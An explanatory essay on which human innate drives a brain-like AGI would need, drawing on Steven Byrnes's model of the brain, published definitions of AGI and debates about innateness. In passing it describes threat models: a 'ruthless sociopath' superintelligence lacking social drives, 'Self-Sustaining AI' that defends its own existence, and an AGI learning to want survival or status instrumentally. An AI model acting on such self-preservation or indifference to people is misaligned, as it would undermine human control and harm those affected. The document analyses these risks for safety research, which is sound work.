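# Which human drives does general intelligence need? Sorting essential from inessential motivation when designing AGI

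## What is being sorted, and why it matters

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical computer system with roughly the breadth of a human mind, able to learn a new science or run a company without a separate program for each job. One way to build an AGI would be to copy how the human brain learns. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, calls the result brain-like AGI. He had such machines in mind when he posed the best-known version of the question of which human drives an AGI needs.

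The designer of an AGI needs a learning algorithm and also has to specify what counts as doing well. Even when the algorithm is finished, the code still needs a function that scores whatever happens to the system. Byrnes (2026), in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, calls the place for this function the reward function slot, and programmers can put anything they like in it. The only reward function that has ever led to general intelligence is the human one, which includes hunger, pain, curiosity, sympathy, pride and a taste for revenge. Nobody knows how to copy all of it, and a good part of it, such as hunger, seems irrelevant to a computer. So the designer has to work out which of these drives a learner needs to become intelligent at all, and which are just part of being a person.

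### Rewards, drives and goals

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the agent so that whatever led to high rewards becomes more likely. The rule that computes the reward is the reward function. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, give the example of the chess program AlphaZero, whose reward function checks for checkmate and returns +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. The reward function contains nothing about openings or sacrifices; the program found those by playing. The same kind of algorithm gets good at Go if it is given the reward for Go. Byrnes points out that if the reward were always zero, MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, would emit random outputs forever.

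In people, the components of the reward function are the innate drives, which some of the literature calls primary rewards. Each is a built-in source of reward or aversion. Sugar tastes good and burns hurt, and no child has to learn that they should. As a first approximation one could write the score at any moment as

r = r(food) + r(pain) + r(curiosity) + r(other people) + …

and then the sorting problem is which terms to keep. The real function is messier than a sum. In Byrnes's account an undernourished animal gets more reward for finding food and also becomes less sensitive to pain, so the terms depend on one another, and deleting one may change how the rest behave.

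Explicit goals, unlike drives, are learned. Byrnes's example is wanting to get out of debt. The brainstem has no debt circuit, so a person has to learn what money and creditors are. The wish to be rid of debt comes from that knowledge and from what the person already found good or bad. In a simpler case, a child touches a hot stove, the pain drive delivers a punishment, and the learning algorithm ties the punishment to the act. From then on, the mere thought of touching the stove is unpleasant, so avoiding it becomes a goal that the child plans around.

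That works for stoves, but it doesn't explain how fixed circuitry comes to punish anything as abstract as debt. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay by Adam Marblestone in the magazine Asterisk, illustrates Byrnes's answer with the shame of making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires. No innate circuit represents "admired scientist". Byrnes proposes that the brain contains hundreds or thousands of small predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one innate signal (such as the one for crying, the one for goosebumps, or an overall verdict of good or bad) from whatever the person is thinking. Once a predictor has learned that looking foolish in front of important people tends to come just before the innate signal behind shame, imagining the scene is enough to set the signal off. Marblestone is sympathetic to the idea but says nobody has fully worked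 out the biology or the algorithm.

Ordinary words for motives therefore make a poor inventory of drives. Byrnes does not expect each English word to match one innate circuit. People learn the concept of "altruism", but the drive behind it is whatever circuitry makes helping feel good to most people, and that circuitry may be nothing like what the word describes. The same goes for "pride" and "revenge" on the list above.

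### The brain in two parts

Byrnes locates all the innate drives in one small part of the brain. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022, revised 2026), he claims that the outputs of the cortex, the striatum (a deep structure involved in choosing actions) and the cerebellum at first help the animal no more often than chance would, and improve only through learning within its lifetime. He calls these parts the Learning Subsystem and puts them at over 90% of the human brain by volume. He stresses that they are not a blank slate, because the genome still supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns, though not the content.

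He calls the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. It works from birth, runs reflexes, contains the innate drives and sends rewards to the Learning Subsystem. It also has crude senses of its own. In mice, a brainstem circuit that detects incoming birds connects directly to a circuit for running away. The genome could not attach this escape reflex to the visual cortex, because it isn't fixed in advance which cortical neurons will represent birds. On this view, the cortex learns in much the same way in squirrels and humans, and squirrels end up burying nuts while humans seek social status because their Steering Subsystems reward different things.

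If that is right, the designer's problem is much smaller, because everything to be sorted is in less than a tenth of the brain.

Some of the evidence comes from newborns. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper in which Blumberg and Adolph argue that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. He is wary of this literature, though, since researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns even imitate someone sticking out their tongue. Another argument is that the cortex has a similar structure throughout and yet handles vision, language and planning, as one would expect of a general learner with different inputs in different places. A third argument concerns the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells. A genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify every connection among them, so some of the wiring is probably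 random, and any circuit that uses their output would have to learn to interpret it. Byrnes is most persuaded by the fact that he has assumed all this for years and keeps finding good explanations of other facts about the brain. That is a fair reason for him to be confident, but a weaker reason for anyone who hasn't checked the explanations one by one.

Chen and Macosko draw evidence from recent atlases of the mouse brain, which classify cells by the genes active in them. The atlases show the greatest variety of neuron types in the hypothalamus, brainstem and nearby deep regions, while the cortex, striatum and cerebellum mostly repeat a few types. This looks like a learning system that evolution enlarged by copying, next to a large collection of special-purpose circuits. The atlases are independent of Byrnes, but Chen and Macosko's interpretation isn't. They credit him with inspiring the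 idea and helping with the writing, and their paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed. A count of cell types also doesn't show that cortical connections start out random, and some of the variety in the brainstem must serve reflexes unrelated to drives, such as swallowing. Chen and Macosko also list stimulation studies, which bear on drives more directly. Activating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch or nausea, and stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus in some people brought on despair, shame or extreme generosity. These studies show that the deep regions can generate such states, but they don't rule out contributions from other regions.

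The main doubt is how much of the cortex starts without content. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, whom Byrnes lists as opponents, think that evolution equipped it with specialised modules. More specifically, a commenter on his post objected that animals that have never seen anything, because experimenters kept their eyelids shut, still have cells in the visual cortex that respond to lines at particular angles. This may be compatible with Byrnes's theory, because he allows that learning can begin in the womb, perhaps from waves of spontaneous activity in the retina. In July 2024 he also took the thalamus and the pallidum out of the learning part, which lowered his estimate of its size from 96% of the brain to the present "over 90%". Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details", which seems right.

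This dispute may matter less to a designer than to a neuroscientist. The commenter eventually conceded that whatever evolution put into the cortex probably isn't strictly necessary and is only a head start. If it were necessary, a designer could copy every essential drive and still get a system that failed to learn because it lacked inborn knowledge. From the outside, this would look just like a missing drive.

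### Three kinds of drive

Byrnes sorts what could go in the slot into three categories. The wording of the left-hand column is adapted, and the question marks in the first row are his.

| Kind of drive | Byrnes's examples | Do people have it? | Would an AGI have it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essential (Category A) | Curiosity (?); attention to humans, language or technology (?); help in setting up the learning architecture (?) | Yes, by definition | Yes |
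| Inessential human (Category B) | The drives behind love, guilt, loyalty and a sense of justice; hunger, pain, disgust, awe, fear of spiders | Often, but not always | Only if someone works out how it operates and developers agree to add it |
| Nonhuman (Category C) | Raising a company's bank balance; inventing a better solar cell; doing what a supervisor wants | No | Yes, unless someone talks developers out of it |

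Every item in the essential row has a question mark, and Byrnes says he doesn't really know what belongs there. He thinks a learner starting from nothing needs curiosity, but that a learner with only curiosity might fixate on the shapes of clouds and ignore people, which is why he includes the second item. Both might be necessary only early in training. The third item, which is hardly a drive, covers the rewards, error signals and settings that help establish the architecture of the learning part. Byrnes calls his own paragraph about it unhelpfully vague. He also says there may be essential items he hasn't thought of.

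He is much surer about the row below. He finds it very hard to believe that any aspect of the social drives is essential, pointing to plainly intelligent people whose social drives are unusual or weak. He lists hunger, pain and the others without a separate argument. This category is, by his definition, everything in the human Steering Subsystem that isn't essential, so all the uncertainty about the row above applies here too. If a drive turns out to be necessary, it moves up, however confidently anyone had placed it.

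### What depends on the sort

Developers don't need to take special care to include the essential drives, because if they leave one out, the system won't learn and they will try again. Byrnes thinks these drives may not be very hard to build. There is already a substantial literature on artificial curiosity, and a drive to attend to speech requires little more than a classifier that tells speech from other sounds.

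An AGI can work perfectly well without the inessential drives, so developers may leave them out. Nobody yet knows how the brain implements sympathy, the circuitry could be very messy, and a company racing to build an AGI doesn't need to find out. Byrnes therefore expects developers to copy the learning machinery, add the essential drives, and then add drives toward whatever they want done, such as making money. He considers this dangerous. The AGI would have human kindness only if someone had understood it in time and chosen to add it.

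Byrnes argues that a system without social drives could not reason its way to kindness, however intelligent it was, because an argument moves a listener only if it appeals to something the listener already cares about. If a stranger insists that you ought to put pebbles in your ears, and can say only that your ears really should have pebbles in them, you will not feel moved. Byrnes thinks such a system would respond to ethics in the same way. It could pass an exam on justice and be no more inclined to act justly. His argument rests partly on Hume's law, the principle that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. He acknowledges that not everyone accepts this principle, and someone who rejects it has more reason to hope that such a system could become kind through reasoning.

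Mistaking an essential drive for an inessential one is much easier to detect than the reverse, because the error shows up as soon as the system fails to learn. If people wrongly believe that sympathy is essential, they will probably take false comfort in expecting any intelligent machine to have it, and the machine's performance on ordinary tasks may not prove them wrong.

Once a Steering Subsystem is attached to a cortex, the danger depends on what that subsystem rewards. Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscientist with a similar two-part view of the brain, misses this question when he argues that the cortex by itself has no goals and so poses little danger. Byrnes replies that no one plans to build a cortex by itself.

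All of this assumes that AGI will be brain-like. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, get most of their abilities from imitating human text, and developers then train them further with rewards. Byrnes does not think this approach will produce AGI. Many AI researchers disagree, and Marblestone accepts that if they are right, this model of the brain is of little use for understanding AI safety.

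### Earlier ways of dividing human values

Byrnes published the three categories in February 2022, in the third post of a fifteen-part series that he announced as finished that May. When he revised the series in January 2026, he left the categories unchanged, including their question marks. He had originally described a hunch that an AGI would need something like attention to speech, but he now expects that it would and cites evidence from newborns. The revised conclusion also makes the design of reward functions a research priority in its own right.

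He was not the first to break human motivation into parts with AI in mind. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, started from affective neuroscience, the study of emotion through the brain systems that mammals share. They borrowed a list of seven such systems from Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven: seeking, fear, rage, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. They suggested that human values consist of these mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, called this "simply one possible framing". Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, offered a variant: reward systems common to all mammals, reward systems with specifically human elaborations such as storytelling and gift giving, and the products of many generations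 of people deliberating about their values.

Sarma and colleagues had a different purpose from Byrnes. They imagined an AI that infers what people value by watching them, and they wanted to give it a better first guess so that it could learn from fewer examples. They therefore sorted values by where they came from, while Byrnes sorts drives by whether intelligence needs them, so one of their groups can contain drives that Byrnes would separate. For example, they put seeking, which covers exploration, in the same mammalian group as rage and lust. Byrnes would count something like seeking as essential and leave out rage and lust. So knowing that a drive is ancient, or that every mammal has it, doesn't tell us whether a machine needs it. Sarma and colleagues also worried that much of the biology and psychology they relied on might not replicate, and called for a community effort to check it.

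*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) takes up the mammalian decomposition and argues that aligning an AI with human values does not require an exact copy of the human loss functions (the scores that human learning works to improve). This applies to both projects, but leaves open which parts to copy. The paper adds that the right values for an AI may differ from those of people.

Sorting drives into essential and inessential first requires a standard for general intelligence, and then a way to tell innate drives from the motives that people acquire. After that, a person who lacks a drive and is still intelligent is powerful evidence that the drive is inessential, provided the inference is sound and the clinical record contains such people. Curiosity and the social drives need separate treatment because they are where the disagreement is. Artificial systems then allow a test that no patient can provide,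 since an engineer can leave a drive out from the beginning. It makes sense to ask which inessential drives should be put back only after these steps.

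## Deciding what would count as general intelligence

Whether a drive is essential depends on what it is needed for. Pain is close to essential for a child who has to reach adulthood without serious injury, but useless to a chess program. So anyone who wants to know whether an AGI needs curiosity or sympathy first has to say what the system must be able to do and under what conditions it must acquire that ability. Byrnes sorts the drives using two thought experiments rather than a formal definition of general intelligence.

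### The sociopath and the solar cell

Byrnes writes that he has had the misfortune of getting to know a couple of high-functioning sociopaths very well. They understood language, mathematics, science, technology and themselves, and they carried out elaborate plans. If an AI could do everything that such a person can do, he thinks, we would call it an AGI without hesitating. As an argument with premises, it runs like this:

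1. High-functioning sociopaths can master science and technology and can make and carry out complicated plans.
2. Anything that can do all that they can do is generally intelligent.
3. They lack some of the social drives that most people have, or have them only very weakly.
4. So general intelligence does not require those drives.

Premise 3 is a clinical claim, and the example of two acquaintances can't establish it. Premise 2 defines general intelligence as what an agent can do, whatever moves the agent to do it, so someone who thinks that intelligence includes good judgement about what is worth doing will reject it. The conclusion also applies only to the drives the sociopath lacks. He still gets hungry, feels pain and wonders about things, so his case doesn't show whether general intelligence needs those drives. Byrnes adds that sociopaths seem to keep some social drives, since they would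 rather manipulate people than toys.

In a later post, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes predicts that artificial superintelligence will be a ruthless sociopath unless someone invents new techniques to prevent it. An imaginary optimist in the post objects that humans and language models are both evidence to the contrary. A reader can agree with the optimist and still accept the argument above about sociopaths, because it shows at most that intelligence without sympathy is possible, not that developers will build it.

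The solar cell example comes from an online exchange between Byrnes and a critic who thinks that people have fewer innate social drives than Byrnes supposes. Byrnes says that revenge, pride and a sense of fairness look remarkably well suited to life in a small, close-knit band of hunter-gatherers. An AI whose job is to invent a better solar cell doesn't have to thrive in such a band, so it doesn't need those drives and may not even benefit from them. The critic agreed that the AI could do without the circuits behind anger and justice, but replied that we would still want it to have something like empathy. That reply is about what people would need to live safely with the machine, so it doesn't conflict with Byrnes's point about what the machine needs to invent things.

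One weakness of this test is that a drive can be useful outside the setting it evolved for. A craving for status may have evolved in small bands, but it can still motivate a chemist to work late. Byrnes has an answer in that case, because a reward for better solar cells would keep an AI working just as well. But attention to speech also looks like an adaptation to life among other people, and an AI that never learned language couldn't read a paper about solar cells. So the test works for drives that only supply a reason to work, because a designer can replace them, but it may mislead when a drive also determines what the system learns about.

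Inventing a solar cell is also a narrow task, and a specialised search program might manage it. Byrnes describes AGI more broadly in his short FAQ, *Artificial General Intelligence*, where he imagines giving an AI seed capital and asking it to found a company. He says ChatGPT is definitely not that kind of AI. In a discussion titled *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks*, one participant complains that Byrnes demands problem-solving at the level of a human genius. Another defends the high bar, arguing that everything interesting humanity does comes from things most people can't do.

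Which drives count as essential depends partly on how high we set the standard for general intelligence. If a person who lacks a drive can hold down an ordinary job, that is good evidence that ordinary competence doesn't require the drive, but weaker evidence that founding a company or a new branch of physics doesn't. Byrnes guesses that people with typical social drives are, if anything, slightly underrepresented among the most brilliant scientists. If he is right, a higher standard won't make social drives essential, though it might strengthen the case for curiosity.

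### Published definitions

Researchers have proposed many definitions of AGI, and a system can qualify under some but not others. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definition it considered, only those based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on a profile of human abilities, or on how efficiently a system acquires new skills, did not. The result was inconclusive for the economic definitions because evidence about replacing workers was missing. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so the details may not hold up, but the disagreement between families is clear from the definitions themselves.

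The most abstract of them is the one that Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, distilled from ten definitions by psychologists: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
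- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
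- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π), with a capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description gets a weight of about one millionth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue performs very badly in all the others. Nobody can compute K, the length of an environment's shortest description, exactly, so the formula defines intelligence but doesn't provide a test for it.

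Legg and Hutter put the reward in the environment. The agent always has the same goal, to collect as much reward as possible, and each environment determines what earns it. They allow that an agent might be intelligent without any objective, but then nobody could observe its intelligence. They concede that people don't work this way, since the pain of touching something hot arises inside the person. A more accurate model, they write, would have a separate "goal system" that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent. This is very close to Byrnes's Steering Subsystem. For convenience, they treat the goal system as part of the environment, so their definition doesn't address which drives an agent ought to have. An agent needs some reward to score, but no particular human drive. To critics who complain that the formula omits emotion, Legg and Hutter reply that emotion matters only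 if it has a measurable effect on performance.

Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. Other weights would give different scores. The choice of weights matters for the social drives because a world full of people presumably takes a long program to describe and so contributes almost nothing to the total. Legg and Hutter also wonder whether a human would score all that well compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Anyone who adopts their standard therefore gives up the sociopath argument's assumption that a capable person is a clear case of general intelligence.

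*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) keeps that assumption. It defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its score gives equal weight to ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

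None of the ten abilities is a drive. Hendrycks and colleagues test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, as a form of reasoning, and they count cognitive empathy as common sense. A system that understood how people feel would lose no marks for not caring about them. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain, so that strength in one can't make up for collapse in another. If a missing drive ruined a single ability, the system would lose at most ten points out of a hundred if the scores were simply added, but under this stricter rule it might not count as generally intelligent at all.

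Economic definitions count the work that a system can take over. Aguilera Briones cites surveys that ask experts when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Hendrycks and colleagues call such machines Replacement AI and distinguish them from AGI, partly because the tasks include physical work. They also mention that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Scientific definitions count discoveries instead. Byrnes's solar cell is one example, and another is Hendrycks and colleagues' Recursive AI, which could do all of AI research without human help. An employer pays for results, so a system's motives matter only where they affect its work, though they could affect it often in a job that runs for months without supervision.

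These standards also differ over learning. Legg and Hutter criticise ordinary IQ tests for mostly measuring what a person already knows, and they prefer tests in which the subject has to adapt to feedback. In their formula the agent earns reward from its first step, so it learns during the test, though it may start with built-in knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues examine a finished system. They test whether it can keep storing new memories, and GPT-5 scored zero on this, but about half of its points came from general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, where training on vast amounts of human text helps most. Economic standards and Google DeepMind's proposed levels of AGI also apply to finished systems. DeepMind's Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues grade what an AI can do instead of how it does it, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence,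 Where’s the Finish Line?*. None of these standards requires a system to start from nothing, as a brain-like AGI would.

### Four ways to misread "essential"

People who agree on a definition can still disagree about whether a drive is essential, partly because a drive can be unnecessary in principle but indispensable in practice. In *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012) argue that perception, planning and memory, as separate functions, would make an ideal universal agent faster but add nothing to what it could eventually do. They extend the idea to motives. An agent whose only goal is survival can't learn from experience that death is bad, because it can't learn after dying, so pain serves as a rule of thumb for avoiding death. An agent without curiosity may discover that knowledge is useful if it lives long enough. But they suspect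 that an agent with no such help would have to repeat the whole of evolution, which would take more time than any developer has. It is therefore more useful to define "essential" relative to the data, computing power and time that a developer could actually get.

An example from Legg and Hutter shows that the length of a test can change which agent scores higher. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step and keeps doing it. Another explores for 80 steps, averaging only 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the first agent has about 90 points and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at step 640 and stays ahead from then on. A researcher who stopped the experiment at step 500 would conclude that exploration was a handicap.

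A drive may also be essential during training but unnecessary afterwards. Byrnes thinks this is true of curiosity. An AGI that already knows a lot about the world will look for information when it needs some for its solar cell, because it has learned that this helps. At the start of training it knows nothing and hasn't learned this yet, so it needs curiosity. If he is right, engineers could switch the drive off in a finished system, see no loss of ability, and wrongly conclude that the system had never needed it.

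The drives a single agent needs may differ from those a society needs. The sociopath learned to talk from other people, and the science he understands is the work of many generations. His case may show that one agent can do without sympathy in a world where other people have it, but it can't show that a population of sociopaths would have developed science. Anne Anastasi, whom Legg and Hutter quote, defined intelligence as the abilities required for survival and advancement within a particular culture, so on her definition the drives an agent needs depend on the culture around it. A developer who builds one AGI and gives it a library can ignore this, but it matters to anyone who hopes to raise thousands of AGIs together in a simulation with no human culture to copy.

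The last confusion is between being able to do something and doing it unprompted. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, defines weak autonomy as choosing one's own means to a goal that someone else has set, and strong autonomy as setting one's own goals and values. A system could pass every test from Hendrycks and colleagues and then sit idle until the next question. Hendrycks and colleagues list Self-Sustaining AI, which acquires resources and defends its own existence, separately from AGI and say it might arrive before or after. Byrnes's company founder needs more initiative than a system that only answers test questions, because it has to take thousands of steps that nobody spelled out, but its goal still comes from outside, so weak autonomy is enough. It needs some reward to keep it going, but that reward needn't resemble anything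 in a human.

Yamada holds that a strongly autonomous system must be able to rebuild its own standards of evaluation. People can do this only up to a point. They take up and abandon goals all the time, but they can't decide to stop getting hungry. So an AGI could set its own goals the way people do and still have a fixed set of innate drives that its designer chose.

### Five drives under three standards

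The entries below are inferences from the definitions, with "essential" in the practical sense.

| Drive | Universal intelligence | Abilities of a well-educated adult | Economic or scientific work | Does the verdict change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curiosity | Inessential for an ideal agent; perhaps essential for a real one | Probably essential if the system learns from nothing | Probably essential early in training | Yes |
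| Pain | Inessential, since low reward does the same job | Inessential, since the tests leave out touch and movement | Inessential for research; physical jobs may require some signal of damage | Yes, if physical jobs count |
| Sympathy | Inessential | Inessential, since only understanding counts | Inessential for solar cells; uncertain for care work | Perhaps |
| Revenge | Inessential | Inessential | Inessential | No |
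| Attention to speech | Inessential, since few environments contain speech | Perhaps essential if the system learns from nothing | Perhaps essential early in training | Yes |

The ideal agent in the top row is AIXI, designed by Hutter. It has the highest possible universal intelligence, but no computer can run it. AIXI considers every environment it might be in and every future that might follow, then picks the action with the highest expected reward. It explores whenever exploring would raise its expected reward, so it doesn't need a curiosity drive.

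Whether a system needs curiosity and attention to speech depends much more on whether it has to learn from nothing than on whether general intelligence is defined by an exam or a job. One reader of Byrnes's post suggested starting with a trained language model and adding rewards to it, and a developer who did that might not have to build in either drive. Sympathy is harder to classify because of jobs such as nursing. An employer can check how a nurse behaves but not what the nurse feels, so an AI that imitated concern perfectly would be good enough. None of the definitions settles whether a system without sympathy could keep up the imitation through years of night shifts.

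### Does the choice of standard settle the answer?

A sceptic could say that the choice of standard for AGI already settles which drives are essential. If AGI means passing exams, we can rule out sympathy without studying sociopaths, but if it means being able to live well among other people, sympathy is essential. Aguilera Briones raises a political version of this worry: whoever fixes the definition decides when people can say that AGI has arrived, and some of those who propose definitions stand to profit from the answer.

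The objection succeeds against any standard that includes a motive. Someone who defines general intelligence as including concern for others has made sympathy essential by definition, and has found out nothing about how machines learn. The standards in the table don't mention particular drives, but that doesn't make every drive inessential. For example, attention to speech isn't among the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test, but a learner might need it to acquire several of them. For most drives, including this one, only evidence from people, animals and machines can show whether a learner needs them to meet a given standard.

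The best reply is to set aside the word "intelligence" and ask which drives a learner needs before it can run a company or do original research. Those abilities are what would make an AGI valuable and dangerous, whether or not people called it intelligent. The sociopath argument still holds under this change, as long as some sociopaths can do such work.

A reasonable standard for a brain-like AGI is that it starts without learned content and, given access to human culture, becomes able to do the scientific and commercial work of a capable adult. Someone else may supply the goal, and a developer must be able to afford the training. This standard is stricter than the test from Hendrycks and colleagues because it considers how the system acquired its abilities, but looser than Replacement AI because it leaves out physical work and jobs in which the customer is paying for someone to care.

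## Telling innate drives from learned motives

Almost everyone wants money, but people learn to want it, just as they learn to want to be out of debt. Byrnes says he likes money because he has used it to get lots of other things he likes. So the desire for money doesn't belong on a list of innate drives. Since it isn't part of the reward function, a developer can't remove it from there, and an AGI that finds money useful will probably learn to want some.

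A list of innate drives should also exclude any motive that people learn or reason their way to. Otherwise, a designer may wrongly expect to keep such a motive out of a machine by not building it in. Suppose she doesn't want a machine that craves status. If the craving comes from an innate drive, she can leave that drive out. But if people learn to want status because it is useful, a machine that lives among people may learn to want it too, whatever she puts in the reward function.

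### Three routes to a common motive

Byrnes distinguishes three ways most people could end up wanting the same thing. An innate drive may push them toward it, as with sex. They may have learned from their own experience that it leads to good things, which is why people check the weather forecast before going out. Or they may have reasoned their way to wanting it or picked up the desire from others, which is how people who have never been to prison come to want to avoid it. Only the innate drive is part of the reward function.

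Byrnes drew up this scheme while arguing with Jacob Cannell, the critic who agreed that an AI could invent solar cells without a circuit for anger. Cannell runs a startup and writes about neuroscience and AI in his spare time. Both accept that people have motives of all three kinds, but they disagree about which motives belong to which kind. Byrnes set out the dispute in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, with Cannell's replies inserted.

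Some philosophers think science should drop the word "innate". Paul Griffiths objects that people use it for three different things: traits that develop in the same way across many environments, traits that every member of a species has, and traits that natural selection favoured. Traits often have only one or two of these properties. Peter Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, keeps the word but defines it as "unlearned", and treats Griffiths's three properties as evidence that something is innate. That definition suits the problem of sorting drives for AGI, because the designer needs to know what has to be in place before learning starts.

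Wanting something for its own sake doesn't show that the desire is innate, though people easily assume it does. Children who get their broccoli with sugar or peanut butter come to enjoy it plain, and rats that have learned to fear a light because it came with electric shocks go on fearing it after the shocks stop. Psychologists call such acquired values secondary rewards and punishments, and they can feel as basic as the primary ones. Innate settings can also change. Carruthers points out that mammals innately dislike bitter tastes, yet people can learn to enjoy them.

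### Tests of innateness and how they mislead

A baby mouse that has never seen a bird runs away the first time something bird-like comes at it. It hasn't learned this from experience, and it can't have worked it out. Byrnes takes such behaviour in a very young or simple animal as clear evidence of innateness. But an innate reaction isn't necessarily a drive. Byrnes imagines a robot with a learning algorithm and separate firmware that takes control when the battery runs low and steers the robot to its charger. The robot will look as if it wants to recharge even if its reward function contains nothing about batteries. Looking for behaviour that is present from the start can also miss real drives, because some mature late. No infant shows adult sexual desire, and Carruthers warns that it is extremely hard to tell late maturation from learning.

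Drives that people share with related species are also good candidates for innate drives, since common inheritance is the simplest explanation. Byrnes compares human status-seeking to the status hierarchies of the Arabian babbler, a bird. But birds and people are distant relatives, and two species that face the same problem may learn the same solution. Comparing species also misses drives that only humans have. Toward the end of their first year, babies start pointing out interesting things to adults, while chimpanzees that learn a picture language use it almost entirely to ask for what they want.

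Byrnes gives a lot of weight to motives that persist even when they do the person no good, such as anger at fictional characters and furniture. If anger were only a learned strategy, he argues, people should stop getting angry where it doesn't work. He allows that they might have learned that anger usually works without learning the exceptions. The rats that still fear a harmless light are a reason to take that possibility more seriously than he does.

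Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Byrnes is "pretty sure" that some people care much more about status than others, and that how much they care depends on their genes and hardly at all on the families that raised them. He says this would be odd if caring about status were merely a good strategy that people discover. His further claim that an innate drive pretty much has to be heritable is too strong, because a drive that everyone had in equal strength would have a heritability of zero. Learned motives can also be heritable. Tall people are more likely to do well at basketball, so a love of basketball might be heritable even if nobody has an innate drive for it. Cannell similarly suggests that genes might set how much weight a child's brain gives to curiosity and how much to gaining control, and that children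 with different settings would then learn to care about status to different degrees.

The most direct evidence that a drive is innate is physiological. Particular signalling molecules in the brain make an animal hungry, and some emotions have involuntary expressions that look the same everywhere. Byrnes admits a gap in his case, which is that he knows of no spot in the hypothalamus or brainstem where stimulation makes a person feel high-status.

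### Four motives that Byrnes and Cannell dispute

Cannell thinks a few simple drives and a powerful learning algorithm can account for most of what people want. His main two drives are curiosity and empowerment (roughly, a drive to keep many options open), and he adds innate circuitry for anger, altruism and sexual attraction. Byrnes thinks the list is much longer.

Byrnes had used staying alive as an example of something that innate drives might make people want as an end in itself. Cannell objected that no one is born with a concept of death. Byrnes conceded the point and changed his example to avoiding injury, since pain is an obvious innate drive to do so. But people can also avoid injury by reasoning, as when an athlete turns down a risky outing before a big game. So a list of innate drives should include pain but not self-preservation. Leaving pain out of an AGI wouldn't make it indifferent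 to its own destruction, since almost any long-term plan would give it a reason to survive.

Byrnes's best argument about revenge is that people crave it intensely, rather than seeking it because they once found that it benefits them. Some will ruin everything else in their lives to get it. A vengeful reputation does protect people, because others learn not to provoke them, but a vengeful person may never have thought of that. Cannell doesn't dispute the craving, but he thinks that anger and planning are both innate and that revenge is what happens when someone plans while angry, so it needs no circuit of its own. Byrnes is open to the idea that a single innate reaction underlies revenge, pride and schadenfreude, but leans against it, because disgust and eye contact seem to have dedicated circuits that also contribute to social emotions.

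Cannell seems right that "revenge" is the wrong name for the component. Renaming it changes less for the designer than it might seem, because both men still put some innate anger on the list.

Byrnes has since sketched how punishment could develop from something simpler. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, he imagines that Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, but the family can only have one. Beth is making Alice's evening worse by arguing for sushi, so Alice's brain shifts Beth slightly from "friend" toward "enemy". At the "enemy" end of that scale, seeing the other person suffer feels good. Everyone then learns to recognise this pattern, so someone who admires Doris can show support for what Doris likes by getting angry at people who go against it. Byrnes calls this speculative, and as far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that would record who is a friend and who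 is an enemy.

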